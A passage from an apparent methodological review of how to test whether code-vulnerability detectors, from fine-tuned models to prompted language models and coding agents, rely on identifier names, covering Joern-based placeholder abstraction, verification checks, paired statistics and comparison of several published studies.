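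Code that doesn't parse properly may still produce a graph, since Joern tolerates missing parts. Semgrep, which makes code-analysis tools, describes C and C++ source as "very ambiguous and inherently multi-file". For example, `item * next;` declares a pointer if `item` is a type, but if `item` is a variable it multiplies two values and discards the result. Without the header file that defines `item`, a parser has to guess. One warning sign is a node of type UNKNOWN, which Joern uses for code that fits no other type:

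```scala
cpg.all.filter(_.label == "UNKNOWN").size
```

An UNKNOWN node is a reason to inspect the function, but it doesn't prove that parsing failed. Joern's *CdtParser* documentation also lists a component for logging parse problems. If the tester can't repair a function, they should remove both versions from the test and report how many functions they removed. Functions with heavy macro use or unusual syntax are more likely to fail, so dropping them without reporting it could make the test set look more representative than it is.

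A placeholder that replaces a string should keep its quotation marks. `printf("Done\n")` is safe, but `printf(STRING0)` looks like a call that takes its format from a variable. If an attacker controls that variable, format codes can make `printf` read or write memory it shouldn't. A model that flags `printf(STRING0)` may therefore be right about the code it was given. Even a quoted placeholder can introduce an error if its length differs from the original string's. In `char tag[4] = "abc";`, the string exactly fills the array, but `"STRING0"` wouldn't fit.

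### Checking the altered code

The first check is to parse the altered file again and look for new errors or UNKNOWN nodes. A lost brace or quotation mark usually shows up here.

The script next walks through the two syntax trees in the same order and checks that each pair of nodes has the same type and position among its siblings. Names and strings may differ only by the replacements in the map. The comparison shouldn't use the full code text of larger nodes, because the text of a call includes its arguments and will differ whenever one of them has a new name.

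Besides comparing the trees, the script must check which declaration each use refers to, because the faulty `copy_head` has the same tree as the original. Groppe and colleagues call the link between a use and its declaration "name dependence", and they point out that removing names from a syntax tree loses this link unless the graph records it separately. They argue that if the link is kept, code with exactly the same meaning can be written using different names. A renaming script can check this by confirming that each use leads to the corresponding declaration in both graphs.

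A simpler version of this check is to count how often each variable is used, excluding declarations. In `copy_head`, each `n` is used once, but in the faulty version VAR1 is used twice and VAR2 is never used. Counts can miss two errors that cancel out, so comparing individual links is better where the script can do it.

Replacing every placeholder in the altered file with its original text tests the map. The result should match the untouched copy exactly. The script should replace whole tokens, since a plain search for STRING1 would also change the first part of STRING10.

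The last check is to compile and run both versions where possible. It helps to compile the original first, because an extracted function may fail for lack of headers even before renaming. If only the names of local variables and parameters have changed, the same compiler with the same settings should normally produce the same machine instructions, as long as debugging information is off. Comparing those instructions is a stronger check than running a few tests, which cover only the inputs chosen for them.

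The table shows the checks applied to two faulty renamings and to the `"STRING0"` version of `make_label`, where the script worked as intended.

| Check | Wrong `n` in `copy_head` | Collision in `below_limit` | `"STRING0"` in `make_label` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse again | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Compare trees | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Count uses | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Restore the original | Passes | Fails | Passes |
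| Compile | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Run and compare | Fails if `len` is above 16 | Fails if `m` was below the limit | Fails for every name |

The faulty `copy_head` passes the restoration check because VAR1 and VAR2 both map back to `n`. A test run with `len` equal to 16 would not reveal the error either, since both versions then copy 16 bytes.

The last column shows why string replacement needs separate treatment. `make_label` passes every check except running, yet it has lost its vulnerability. Once whole strings have changed, matching trees, correct links and a successful restoration still show that the script followed its instructions, but they no longer show that the two programs behave alike. Comparing machine code can't show this either, because the stored text will differ and a compiler may treat a call to `sprintf` differently when its format changes. Running the program is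 also less informative, because a different message on the screen may be harmless or may mean that the flaw has gone.

The tester can make the changes in two stages, first renaming identifiers, running all the checks and saving that version, and then replacing the strings. A script can confirm that the second stage changed only string literals, but someone still has to decide whether each changed format string, query or password was part of the flaw. For a large dataset, they could review every string passed to a formatting or database function and a random sample of the rest.

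### Other ways to make the replacement

Tree-sitter is a parsing library that produces syntax trees even from incomplete code. In its *Query Syntax*, a pattern such as `(string_literal)` matches nodes of that type, so strings are easy to find. Li and colleagues used Tree-sitter to extract the syntax trees, calls and data flow that they added to some prompts, but used Joern for the placeholders.

A plain Tree-sitter tree doesn't link each use of a name to its declaration. The text editor Helix adds these links with extra queries that mark scopes, definitions and references. A tester could do the same, but would have to handle C's rules about shadowing and about where a declaration takes effect. Tree-sitter does make parsing failures easy to find. It marks unrecognised text with ERROR nodes and adds MISSING nodes for absent tokens such as a semicolon, according to notes by a developer who publishes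 as huydo862003. Tree-sitter is a good choice for replacing strings alone, or as a second parser to check Joern's output.

Clang, a compiler for C and related languages, has to resolve names correctly to compile code. Its front end, the part that reads and analyses source code, also tracks which text came from a macro. This makes it the safest of these tools for a project that builds. But it needs the project's headers and compiler settings, and without them it may fail to resolve the types in an extracted function and may build an incomplete syntax tree. Joern is more practical for a dataset of isolated functions, and its graph format also covers other languages, including Java, Python and PHP.

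A language model can rename variables from a one-sentence instruction, without a parser. But it generates the whole function again and may introduce errors, such as missing one use of a variable or replacing an unsafe `strcpy` with a safer call. The second error would be especially damaging because the tester would then count a correct "safe" answer as a missed vulnerability.

It makes more sense to have a model write the renaming script. A script with a bug tends to make the same mistake on similar functions, so a tester who finds one case can search for the others. *LLMxCPG* reports that general language models at first struggled to write effective Joern queries, and attributes this to the scarcity of material in that query language. Its researchers ran the generated queries on a Joern server and returned the errors to the model to correct. Newer models may need fewer corrections, but the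 script still needs testing because a query can run without errors and select the wrong variable, as the lookup by name did in `copy_head`.

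## Testing models trained to detect vulnerabilities

Once the placeholder code has passed its checks, the tester runs the same trained detector on both versions of every function. This paired design compares each function with itself, so a change in the score can't come from one set of functions being harder than the other.

### Keeping memorised code out of the test

Comparing a detector's scores on the same functions before and after replacing names with placeholders can be misleading if those functions were in its training data. The detector may have memorised the labels of the original functions and fail to recognise the renamed versions, which would lower its score. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the detector uses names as clues to flaws in new code.

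Li and colleagues describe two ways a random split between training and test data lets this happen. The repaired version of a function may land in the training set and the vulnerable version in the test set. Or one commit (a set of changes saved together) may fix the same mistake in several functions, as one did in the emulator QEMU, and the split may put some of those functions in each set. Splitting by commit date, with the older code for training, avoids most of this. Ideally the test code is also newer than the model's pre-training data, since that data often comes from the same public projects.

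The search for functions that become identical after abstraction matters here too. *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found entries in DiverseVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, that had opposite labels but differed only in the function's name. Abstraction would replace that name with FUNC0, making their code identical. The training set is worth abstracting too, only for this search, so that any test function whose abstracted text also occurs there can be dropped.

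Everything else should be the same in both runs, including the threshold (the score above which the detector reports a function as vulnerable), spaces and line breaks. Removing line breaks alone reduced the performance of one of Li and colleagues' detectors by about 6.9 points. Fine-tuning has a random element, so it is better to train the detector several times and run the paired test on each copy. A one-point difference between original and placeholder code means little if two training runs on the same data differ by two points.

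### A small average fall on PrimeVul

Li and colleagues built their test from PrimeVul, which merges four older collections of functions from real projects and labels them more strictly. The older collections tended to label a function vulnerable whenever a security patch changed it, even if the change was unrelated to the flaw. Li and colleagues grouped the functions by type of weakness, sorted each group by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. Because they sorted within each type, a training function of one type can be newer than a test function of another. They checked for both leaks described above and found neither.

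Their training set has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, which matters for a placeholder test. When they trained five small models with all 179,489 safe functions included, the detectors caught on average only about 11% of the vulnerable functions in the test set, so renaming could not lower that figure by much. With balanced training, the detectors caught 75.3% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 73.5% of the safe ones.

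For the abstraction experiment, Li and colleagues chose models of different sizes that had done well in their main comparison. These included UniXCoder, which learned from syntax trees during pre-training, and PDBERT, which learned to predict control and data dependences. They replaced the variables, parameters and strings in 694 vulnerable and 22,450 safe test functions with numbered placeholders, then tested the models on both versions. With the placeholders, the false positive rate fell, the false negative rate rose, and balanced accuracy fell by one percentage point on average.

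The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers replaced the names of called functions. It says that they abstracted "all identifiers and strings", but lists only variables, parameters and strings as what Joern found. Joern stores the name of a called function in a CALL node, not an IDENTIFIER node, so a script that replaced only the listed items would leave `strcpy` and the names of the project's own helper functions unchanged. This reading is more likely, but the paper also suggests that the extra misses may come from the loss of "key function or variable names", which would make more sense if some function names had been replaced. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check the released code before comparing results.

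The paper also describes its result in two ways. The abstract lists abstraction among the "notable challenges" that the models face, whereas the results section calls the models robust to it "to some extent". The rise in missed vulnerabilities supports the abstract, but the results section's description is closer to the size of the effect. The average fall of one point is small compared with the 5.9-point fall in balanced accuracy when the five small detectors moved from PrimeVul to newer code that Li and colleagues had collected, and the 15.8-point fall when the researchers rewrote conditions in negated form in the companion experiment on code structure.

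There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The abstraction test used the PrimeVul functions and not the newer collection, whose 25,536 functions all postdate the pre-training of the models in the main comparison. Some models may have read the original test functions during pre-training, but that is more likely to exaggerate the effect of renaming than to hide it, so it is a poor explanation for such a small fall. A bigger concern is that replacing a format string can remove an overflow, as it did in `make_label`, so some of the vulnerabilities counted as missed may no longer have been there.

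An average can also hide differences between models and between types of flaw. The average across five models falls by one point if each loses one point, but also if one loses five and the rest lose nothing. Li and colleagues found that detectors were good at memory errors where a bounds check is missing, and worse at permission errors, which depend on how a program decides who may do what. A missing bounds check is still visible when names are replaced with placeholders, but a missing permission check may be much harder to see once `is_admin` has become VAR3. A tester with enough examples should therefore report the paired results for each type separately.

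### What a one-point fall can contain

The example below uses the size of Li and colleagues' test set. The starting rates are the averages for their five small detectors with balanced training, and the rates after abstraction are invented to produce a one-point fall. The true negative rate is the share of safe functions that a detector labels safe. Counts are rounded.

| | Original text | Placeholders | Change |
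|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 523 | 488 | −35 |
| Vulnerable, called safe | 171 | 206 | +35 |
| Safe, flagged | 5,949 | 5,276 | −673 |
| Safe, cleared | 16,501 | 17,174 | +673 |
| Recall | 75.3% | 70.3% | −5.0 points |
| True negative rate | 73.5% | 76.5% | +3.0 points |
| Precision | 8.1% | 8.5% | +0.4 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 74.4% | 73.4% | −1.0 point |
| F1 | 0.146 | 0.151 | +0.005 |

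The detector misses about 35 more flaws and raises about 670 fewer false alarms, which slightly lowers its balanced accuracy and slightly raises its F1 score.

The two measures give different results because they weight a missed vulnerability differently. Balanced accuracy gives the 694 vulnerable functions the same total weight as the 22,450 safe ones, so one extra miss cancels out about 32 avoided false alarms (22,450 / 694). Here the detector avoided only 19 false alarms for each extra miss, so balanced accuracy fell.

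F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × vulnerable functions caught / (vulnerable functions in the test set + functions flagged)

On the original text, F1 is 2 × 523 / (694 + 6,472) = 0.146. After abstraction, the numerator shrinks by 6.7% because the detector catches fewer flaws, and the denominator shrinks by 9.9% because it flags far fewer functions, so F1 rises. At these rates, F1 breaks even at about 13 avoided false alarms per extra miss. Abstraction avoids 19 per extra miss, which is enough to raise F1 but below the other measure's break-even rate, so that measure falls.

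F1 also depends on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the test set, even if the detector's behaviour stays the same. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, the rates in the table would give an F1 of 0.746 before abstraction and 0.725 after it, so F1 would fall instead of rising. Balanced accuracy would still be 74.4% before abstraction and 73.4% after it.

Neither weighting of missed flaws against false alarms suits every team. A team that needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm would save about 110 hours of work here but overlook 35 flaws, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the flaws are. Papers should report all four confusion-matrix counts, or at least recall and the true negative rate, so that readers can apply their own weighting.

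### Counting the answers that change

The table still doesn't reveal how many individual answers changed to produce the net 35 extra misses.

McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the answers that changed. If renaming pushed the detector in neither direction, a changed answer would be as likely to go from flagged to missed as from missed to flagged, like the toss of a coin. Call the two counts *b* and *c*. The test statistic is

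(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Here are three ways to arrive at the same 35 extra misses among 694 vulnerable functions:

| Flagged, then missed | Missed, then flagged | Share of answers that changed | Statistic | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 5% | 35.0 | below 0.001 |
| 85 | 50 | 19% | 9.1 | 0.003 |
| 185 | 150 | 48% | 3.7 | 0.06 |

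The detector in the last row is the worst of the three by the working definition of understanding, because renaming changed almost half of its answers, yet its result is the only one that isn't significant at the usual 5% level. McNemar's test measures whether renaming pushes answers in one direction, not how many answers depend on names. A tester needs both the test result and the number of changed answers, separately for vulnerable and safe functions, because combining the two groups would mix changes that lose a vulnerability with changes that raise a false alarm.

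For the safe functions in the example, the fall of 673 false alarms would be statistically significant regardless of how the individual answers changed. But with 22,450 functions, even an unimportant shift will pass a significance test, so the size of the change matters more than the p-value. The test also assumes that functions are independent, but functions from one commit are often similar and the model's answers on them tend to change together, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Repeatedly drawing whole projects at random and recalculating the change each time gives a more realistic range.

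Li and colleagues discuss the rates and the average for abstraction, but not how many individual answers changed. The one-point fall they report could therefore mean that the placeholders had little effect on the detectors' answers, or that the placeholders changed many answers in both directions.

### A sharper fall on Big-Vul

Hinrichs, Diercks and Scandariato (2025), in *Impact of identifier normalization on vulnerability detection techniques*, replaced the names of variables and functions in Big-Vul, an older collection of C and C++ code, with generic ones. LineVul, a detector built on a small pre-trained code model, had an F1 of about 0.9 with the original names, but they report a significant drop on the normalized code. They conclude that detectors of this kind generalise poorly. Llama 3, a much larger general language model from Meta, did badly before fine-tuning but afterwards gave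 consistent results with and without the original names.

They also ran two conventional analysis tools, Flawfinder and CppCheck, which apply fixed rules. Renaming did not affect either tool's score, but both had an F1 of only about 0.1, which again shows that a tool can be unaffected by renaming and still detect vulnerabilities poorly. Flawfinder works largely by searching for C library functions with a history of misuse, such as `strcpy`. If the normalization had replaced those names, Flawfinder should have missed most of what it had found before. Its unchanged score suggests that the normalization left library calls in place and replaced only the project's own function names.

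LineVul's starting F1 of about 0.9 is ordinary for Big-Vul. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) reports 0.92 for CodeBERT, 0.94 for UniXCoder and up to 0.97 for a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, all with original names. CodeBERT is also one of the five small models that Li and colleagues trained on balanced data, and its F1 in that study was 0.147.

Much of that gap comes from the different proportions of vulnerable functions in the two tests. The scores in the Llama study imply that about half of its test functions were vulnerable, compared with 3% in Li and colleagues' test. If half the functions in their test had been vulnerable, the recall and true negative rate they measured for CodeBERT would give an F1 of about 0.72. The rest of the gap, from 0.72 to 0.92, must have other causes, and data quality is an obvious candidate.

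*Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that Big-Vul links more than 3,700 vulnerabilities in 348 projects to the commits that fixed them, and warns that wrong labels and duplicates are a recurring problem in such datasets. *VulValidate* (2026) measured how wrong labels affect LineVul's results. Out of 100 Big-Vul functions that LineVul flagged, about 91 were correct under the original labels, but only 47 were correct under the corrected ones. LineVul's F1 on the corrected labels was 0.594.

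A detector that agrees so well with wrong labels must have learned something other than the flaws. It could be the vocabulary of particular projects or the look of code that developers often patch. Renaming would directly damage the first of these, which would explain a sharp fall. But this can't be the full explanation, because *VulValidate* also found that LineVul's ability to rank vulnerable functions above safe ones hardly changed with the corrected labels. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, went from 0.965 to 0.960. So LineVul's scores carry real information about flaws in Big-Vul, whatever features of the code they depend on. These figures come from single training runs.

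The consistent results for Llama 3 are also ambiguous. If Hinrichs and colleagues fine-tuned it once, on natural code, and then tested it on both versions, the results are evidence that its answers don't depend much on names. If they fine-tuned it separately on each version, the results show only that a model can learn to predict Big-Vul's labels from code without names. The scores also don't show what the model relies on instead. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) argues that a fine-tuned model can score well by recognising the broad purpose of code, such as memory management, without learning the cause of the flaw. Library calls can reveal that purpose even when every variable name has been replaced with a placeholder.

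### Renaming only the parameters

*LLMxCPG* provides a third result, from a detector that reads extracts of code, called slices, rather than whole functions. One fine-tuned model writes Joern queries that select the lines relevant to a possible flaw, and a second one, with 32 billion parameters, judges the resulting slice. In one robustness test, the researchers replaced the names of function parameters in the slices with random tokens and left other names unchanged.

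The tests used three datasets: FormAI, which consists of C programs written by language models and labelled by a formal verification tool; a small part of PrimeVul; and SVEN, a manually checked set of real security fixes. FormAI and PrimeVul had also supplied training data, but SVEN had not.

| Dataset | Vulnerable / safe functions | Recall, original | Recall, renamed | F1, original | F1, renamed |
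|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI | 185 / 198 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| PrimeVul | 40 / 40 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| SVEN | 259 / 259 | 95.3% | 69.8% | 0.705 | 0.614 |

On PrimeVul, the detector caught 18 of 40 vulnerable functions before renaming and 19 after. This is no evidence that renaming changed recall, but it is also little evidence that recall stayed the same, since a test of this size could easily miss a real fall of several points. The identical recall on FormAI is more informative, though a few answers may have changed in each direction and cancelled out.

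On SVEN, the detector missed about 12 vulnerable functions with the original names and about 66 more when the names were changed. We can rule out chance without a record of individual answers, because at most 12 functions can have gone from missed to flagged, so between 66 and 78 must have gone from flagged to missed. Even in the least favourable case, McNemar's statistic is about 48. Accuracy fell from 60.2% to 55.5%. Guessing gives 50% on this balanced test set, so the detector lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

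*LLMxCPG* nevertheless presents the detector as robust to changes in the code, citing its performance on FormAI in particular. That claim is fair for FormAI but hard to accept for SVEN, the dataset that best resembles a user's own code because it contains real code that the detector was not trained on.

The results on SVEN changed in the same direction as in Li and colleagues' test, with more misses and, judging by the precision figures, roughly 45 fewer false alarms. A downward shift in the detector's scores could cause both. The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset from 20 labelled examples (0.334 for SVEN). If random parameter names lower the scores a little, functions that previously scored just above the threshold will fall below it. A tester can check this by saving the scores as well as the answers.

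The experiment also tests only half of the system, because the researchers renamed the parameters after the first model, which writes the queries, had chosen the relevant lines. A company that masks its code would do so before handing it over, and the first model might then choose different lines. A paired test of a detector with several stages should therefore alter the input to the first stage.

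### What could explain the difference

Comparing results across this field is difficult in general. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, reviewed 227 studies and found that researchers often use their own datasets, measures and ways of splitting the data. The three tests here differ in nearly everything:

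| | Li and colleagues | Hinrichs and colleagues | *LLMxCPG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | PrimeVul, split by date within each weakness type | Big-Vul | FormAI, PrimeVul and SVEN |
| Replaced | Variables, parameters and strings | Variables and functions | Parameters |
| Detectors | Several sizes, from small code models up | LineVul and Llama 3 | One 32-billion-parameter model that reads slices |
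| Main measure | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 |
| Effect | Down one point on average | LineVul down sharply, fine-tuned Llama 3 consistent | No real change on two datasets, large fall in recall on SVEN |

The number of names replaced doesn't explain the pattern. *LLMxCPG* replaced the fewest, yet its model stopped detecting a quarter of the vulnerable functions in SVEN, while Li and colleagues replaced strings as well as names and saw a small average effect. Which names were replaced may also matter. Hinrichs and colleagues replaced function names, which can contain real evidence about whether a check takes place. Losing that evidence could explain part of LineVul's fall, but it should also have affected the fine-tuned Llama 3, unless that model had learned to do without those names.

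Model size is not a good explanation either. It fits the contrast between LineVul and Llama 3, but Li and colleagues found some small code models fairly steady. Also, the detector whose performance fell so much on SVEN is several times larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that researchers commonly fine-tune for this task.

The remaining explanation is the data. The best evidence for it comes from *LLMxCPG*, where the same detector and the same kind of renaming gave different results on different datasets. Familiar code may be part of the reason, since the detector held steady on the two sources it had trained on. Yet LineVul's performance fell on Big-Vul, even though it had trained on that kind of code. Big-Vul's wrong labels and duplicates could explain this, because they help a detector score well by remembering projects. PrimeVul's stricter labels and the split by date make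 remembering projects less useful. This is the most plausible explanation of the gap between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Hinrichs and colleagues, but none of the three experiments tests it.

A direct test would require fairly few resources. It would train LineVul and Llama 3 on natural code from Big-Vul and, separately, from PrimeVul. It would then test each detector on held-out functions from its own dataset with only the variables and parameters renamed, then with the project's function names replaced as well, and finally with the strings replaced too. Comparing each result with the result on the unchanged functions would give twelve paired comparisons. If LineVul's performance fell on Big-Vul but not on PrimeVul when only variables and parameters were renamed, the data would be the cause. A drop on both datasets that appeared only once function names were replaced would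 suggest that the replacement had removed evidence the model used.

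## Testing prompted language models and coding agents

A fine-tuned detector returns a number that a threshold converts into an answer, whereas a prompted model writes a reply to a question in ordinary language. The tester therefore has to choose the wording, allow for replies that vary between runs, and decide which replies count as correct. Any of these choices can change the score as much as renaming identifiers does.

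### What changes when the question is in words

Prompt wording can make a large difference to results. In *SoK*, a review of security research on AI for code with new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts on Llama 4 Scout. Both asked the model to describe a function, pick out the risky parts, analyse them and give a verdict. One also asked which vulnerabilities the risky parts might contain and required a fixed closing phrase, "VULN: YES" or "VULN: NO". The model's F1 was 0.617 with these additions and 0.514 without them. A placeholder test therefore needs exactly the same prompt for code with and without placeholders, and a result under one prompt may not hold under another.

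Replies also vary by chance. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Replies can still differ at zero, and Alves and Henriques explain why in *Robustez de LLMs na Detecção de Vulnerabilidades em Contratos Inteligentes*, a 2026 study of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ slightly, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. The rest of the reply may then change too.

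Alves and Henriques ran each test three times and averaged the scores. Sending the original code twice and counting how many answers change also helps, because it gives a baseline. If repetition changes 5% of the answers and renaming changes 7%, most of the changes after renaming are probably not caused by the new names. Once the tester has this baseline, the paired statistics for trained detectors work here too.

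Some models say yes to almost everything. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, gave GPT-4o 143 vulnerable C files from PrimeVul, and it reported at least one flaw in 99% of them. It named the flaw that was actually on record in only 16%. (Xiao Li's group is not the one that abstracted PrimeVul functions with Joern.)

That gap is the reason to ask for more than a yes-or-no verdict. A useful reply to the placeholder version of `greet_user` would give the type of flaw (a buffer overflow), the place (the call to `strcpy`) and the cause (PARAM0 can be longer than the 16 bytes in VAR0). A model that answers "yes" because it suspects the `printf` line has the right verdict but the wrong type, place and cause. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify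 and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight of the most capable models of the time on 228 pieces of code and found incorrect and unfaithful reasoning.

### Fifteen models on renamed files

Xiao Li and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They took 565 vulnerable files in four languages, none longer than 500 lines, and rewrote them in many ways that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. One method, renaming, replaced the names of variables, functions, classes and methods with meaningless strings of letters and digits. They then tested how well fifteen models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families found flaws in the original and rewritten files. The models ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

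Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each report and gave it a score from 1 to 4. Suppose that the flaw on record is a buffer overflow:

| Score | What the model reported | Yes-or-no measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flaws | Miss | Miss |
| 2 | A memory leak | Hit | Miss |
| 3 | The buffer overflow | Hit | Hit |
| 4 | The buffer overflow and a memory leak | Hit | Hit |

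A score of 4 is no better than a 3, since the extra flaw may be a false alarm. Even on the strict measure, a model can score higher by listing many possible flaws, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one. One passage of the paper defines a strict hit as naming the right type, but another requires both type and location, so it is unclear how closely the judge checked the location.

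The researchers call it a downgrade when a file goes from a strict hit to a miss after rewriting, and an upgrade when it goes from a miss to a strict hit. As with the trained detectors, the two can nearly cancel out. Across all the kinds of rewriting on PrimeVul, 8.4% of the comparisons were downgrades and 7.1% were upgrades, so about one result in six changed, but the net loss was 1.3 points.

The paper gives results for renaming model by model. Averaged over the 15 models, the share of files with a strict hit changed as follows:

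| Code | Files | Original | Renamed | Models better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity (smart contracts) | 128 | 58% | 53% | 1 / 1 / 13 |
| C++ | 84 | 19% | 16% | 6 / 0 / 9 |
| Python | 210 | 17% | 17% | 6 / 1 / 8 |
| C (PrimeVul) | 143 | 15% | 12% | 4 / 2 / 9 |

The contracts are the only code on which models consistently did worse without the names. On the other code, several models did better. Xiao Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting can remove misleading surface cues. This is possible, but a change of two points on the 84 C++ files is fewer than two files. Deeper rewriting reduced detection far more than renaming did. DeepSeek-R1 found 29% of the PrimeVul flaws in the original files and 24% after renaming, but only 5% after the most drastic change to the program's structure.

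Across all kinds of rewriting combined, the researchers found that models below 8 billion parameters were the least stable. However, larger models were not clearly more resistant to renaming. On the C++ files, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 29% to 17%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 13% to 15%.

### More reports or better ones

The most striking result is for Qwen2.5-14B on PrimeVul. After renaming, its score on the yes-or-no measure rose from 0.39 (about 56 of 143 files) to 0.80 (about 114), which looks like a great improvement. Its score on the strict measure rose from 0.08 (about 11 files) to about 0.17 (about 24).

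After renaming, the model reported flaws in about twice as many files, but the share of its reports that named the right flaw stayed at about one in five (11 of 56 before, 24 of 114 after).

Whether this is progress depends on how often the model flags safe code as vulnerable. If its false alarm rate also rose by 41 points, its balanced accuracy would be unchanged. The dataset contains only vulnerable files, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and a program that always printed "yes" would score 1.00 on the yes-or-no measure.

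There is also reason to doubt that the names caused the change, because every other kind of rewriting raised the same model's yes-or-no score too. Deleting the comments raised it from 0.39 to 0.65, and changing the layout raised it to 0.78, almost as high as renaming did. GPT-4o produced all of these versions. The researchers checked each rewritten file by hand and corrected errors, so the flaws should still have been there. But GPT-4o may also have tidied the files in ways nobody asked for, making them easier to read or less like production code. The study lacked a control in which GPT-4o copied out the files unchanged, a problem that renaming with a script avoids.

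After renaming, GPT-4o's yes-or-no score on PrimeVul rose from 0.99 to 1.00, but its strict score fell from 0.16 to 0.07. A tester who asked only for a yes or no would have missed that the model had stopped identifying more than half of the flaws it used to find. Here too, much of the drop comes from changing the layout, which alone lowered the strict score to 0.10.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, search a project and often run commands. Xiao Li and colleagues tested two agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, on two sets of 20 files. One set contained the files where rewriting had hurt the ordinary models' performance most, and the other contained those where it had helped most.

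On the first set, Copilot found the known flaw in 18 files with the original names and in 16 after renaming. Codex found it in 15 both times, losing two files and gaining two. GPT-4o fell from 15 to 5 on the same files. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers picked the files for how much rewriting had hurt the results of GPT-4o and the other 14 models, without using the agents' results. Some of GPT-4o's fall therefore comes from the selection.

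On the second set, Copilot's count rose from 13 to 17 and Codex's from 12 to 15. Over both sets combined, each agent found slightly more flaws without the names. The numbers are too small to show that renaming helps, but there is no sign that the agents depend heavily on names. The paper's summary is inconsistent. Its discussion describes very low downgrade rates for the agents, but its formal finding calls the effect of rewriting "almost identical" to that on ordinary models.

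Unlike a model given a single prompt, an agent can look up the original names if the folder contains the project's version history, a test file or a second copy of the function. With internet access, it might also find the original project. To test an agent with placeholders, the tester has to replace names consistently throughout the project and remove the version history, and should read the agent's log to see which files it opened.

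### Names that suggest the wrong answer

Wu and colleagues tested misleading names. They drew 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions in each of C and C++ from Big-Vul and gave them to six prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They also tested UniXcoder, a small model they had fine-tuned on Big-Vul. In one test they gave pointers and arrays alarming names. In two others they gave vulnerable functions names suggesting they were safe, and safe functions names suggesting they were vulnerable.

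The alarming variable names generally had little effect, but the misleading function names usually pushed the models towards the wrong verdict. GPT-4o and UniXcoder were exceptions in one of the two function-name tests. This fits the idea that a function's name works as a summary, which a reader may accept without checking. The results don't show that the models need names, because a model misled by a wrong name might still judge the code correctly with no name at all. This is why Shen and colleagues treat missing names and contradictory names as separate conditions in Face/Off.

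The size of the effect is harder to determine because Wu and colleagues give accuracy for each test only in charts, and their summary figures combine renaming with other changes to the code. On those combined figures, GPT-4o was the most stable, with an average relative fall of 4.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least stable, at 19.1%. The sample counts in the appendix also list only vulnerable functions for the test that should use safe ones, and only safe functions for the test that should use vulnerable ones, so it isn't certain which result belongs to which test.

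GPT-4o's first place here seems inconsistent with the halving of its strict score on PrimeVul. The two studies differed in how they changed the code and in what they asked the model. Wu and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers, and GPT-4o's performance on such questions looked steady in both studies.

UniXcoder had the best F1 on the unchanged code, about 0.85 against 0.61 to 0.66 for the prompted models. But it was trained on Big-Vul's unreliable labels, so some of its lead may come from reproducing their errors, which a prompted model has no way to learn.

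### Comments that contain the answer

Alves and Henriques renamed identifiers more cleanly, with a script that used each contract's syntax tree to replace the names of variables, functions and contracts with x001, x002 and so on, without moving any line. The test set, SmartBugs Curated, has 143 contracts with 207 labelled vulnerabilities. Four open-weight models had to report each flaw's category and exact line number, and a report one line off counted as wrong.

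Renaming lowered F1 by 7.3% to 30.2%, depending on the model. Removing the comments instead lowered it by at least 89% in every model. The researchers conclude that text which never runs strongly influences the models. That is true here because the comments they removed included the dataset's own vulnerability markings, where a model could read many of the answers. This would also explain why the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest score on the original contracts.

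It means that the comparison of original and renamed contracts says little about names, since both versions contained the markings. A second experiment gives a better comparison. The models had often pointed to blank lines or to lines near the right one, so the researchers put a number in front of every line. With numbered lines, the models could score well above zero even without comments, and the effect of renaming becomes visible:

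| Model | F1, original | F1, renamed | F1, no comments, numbered lines | F1, the same and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.684 | 0.196 | 0.175 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.410 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.274 |

In the last two columns, three models lose between 1.6 and 2.5 points, which could be little more than variation between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the four, loses 6.4 points, or about 19% of its score, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that bigger models have stopped relying on names.

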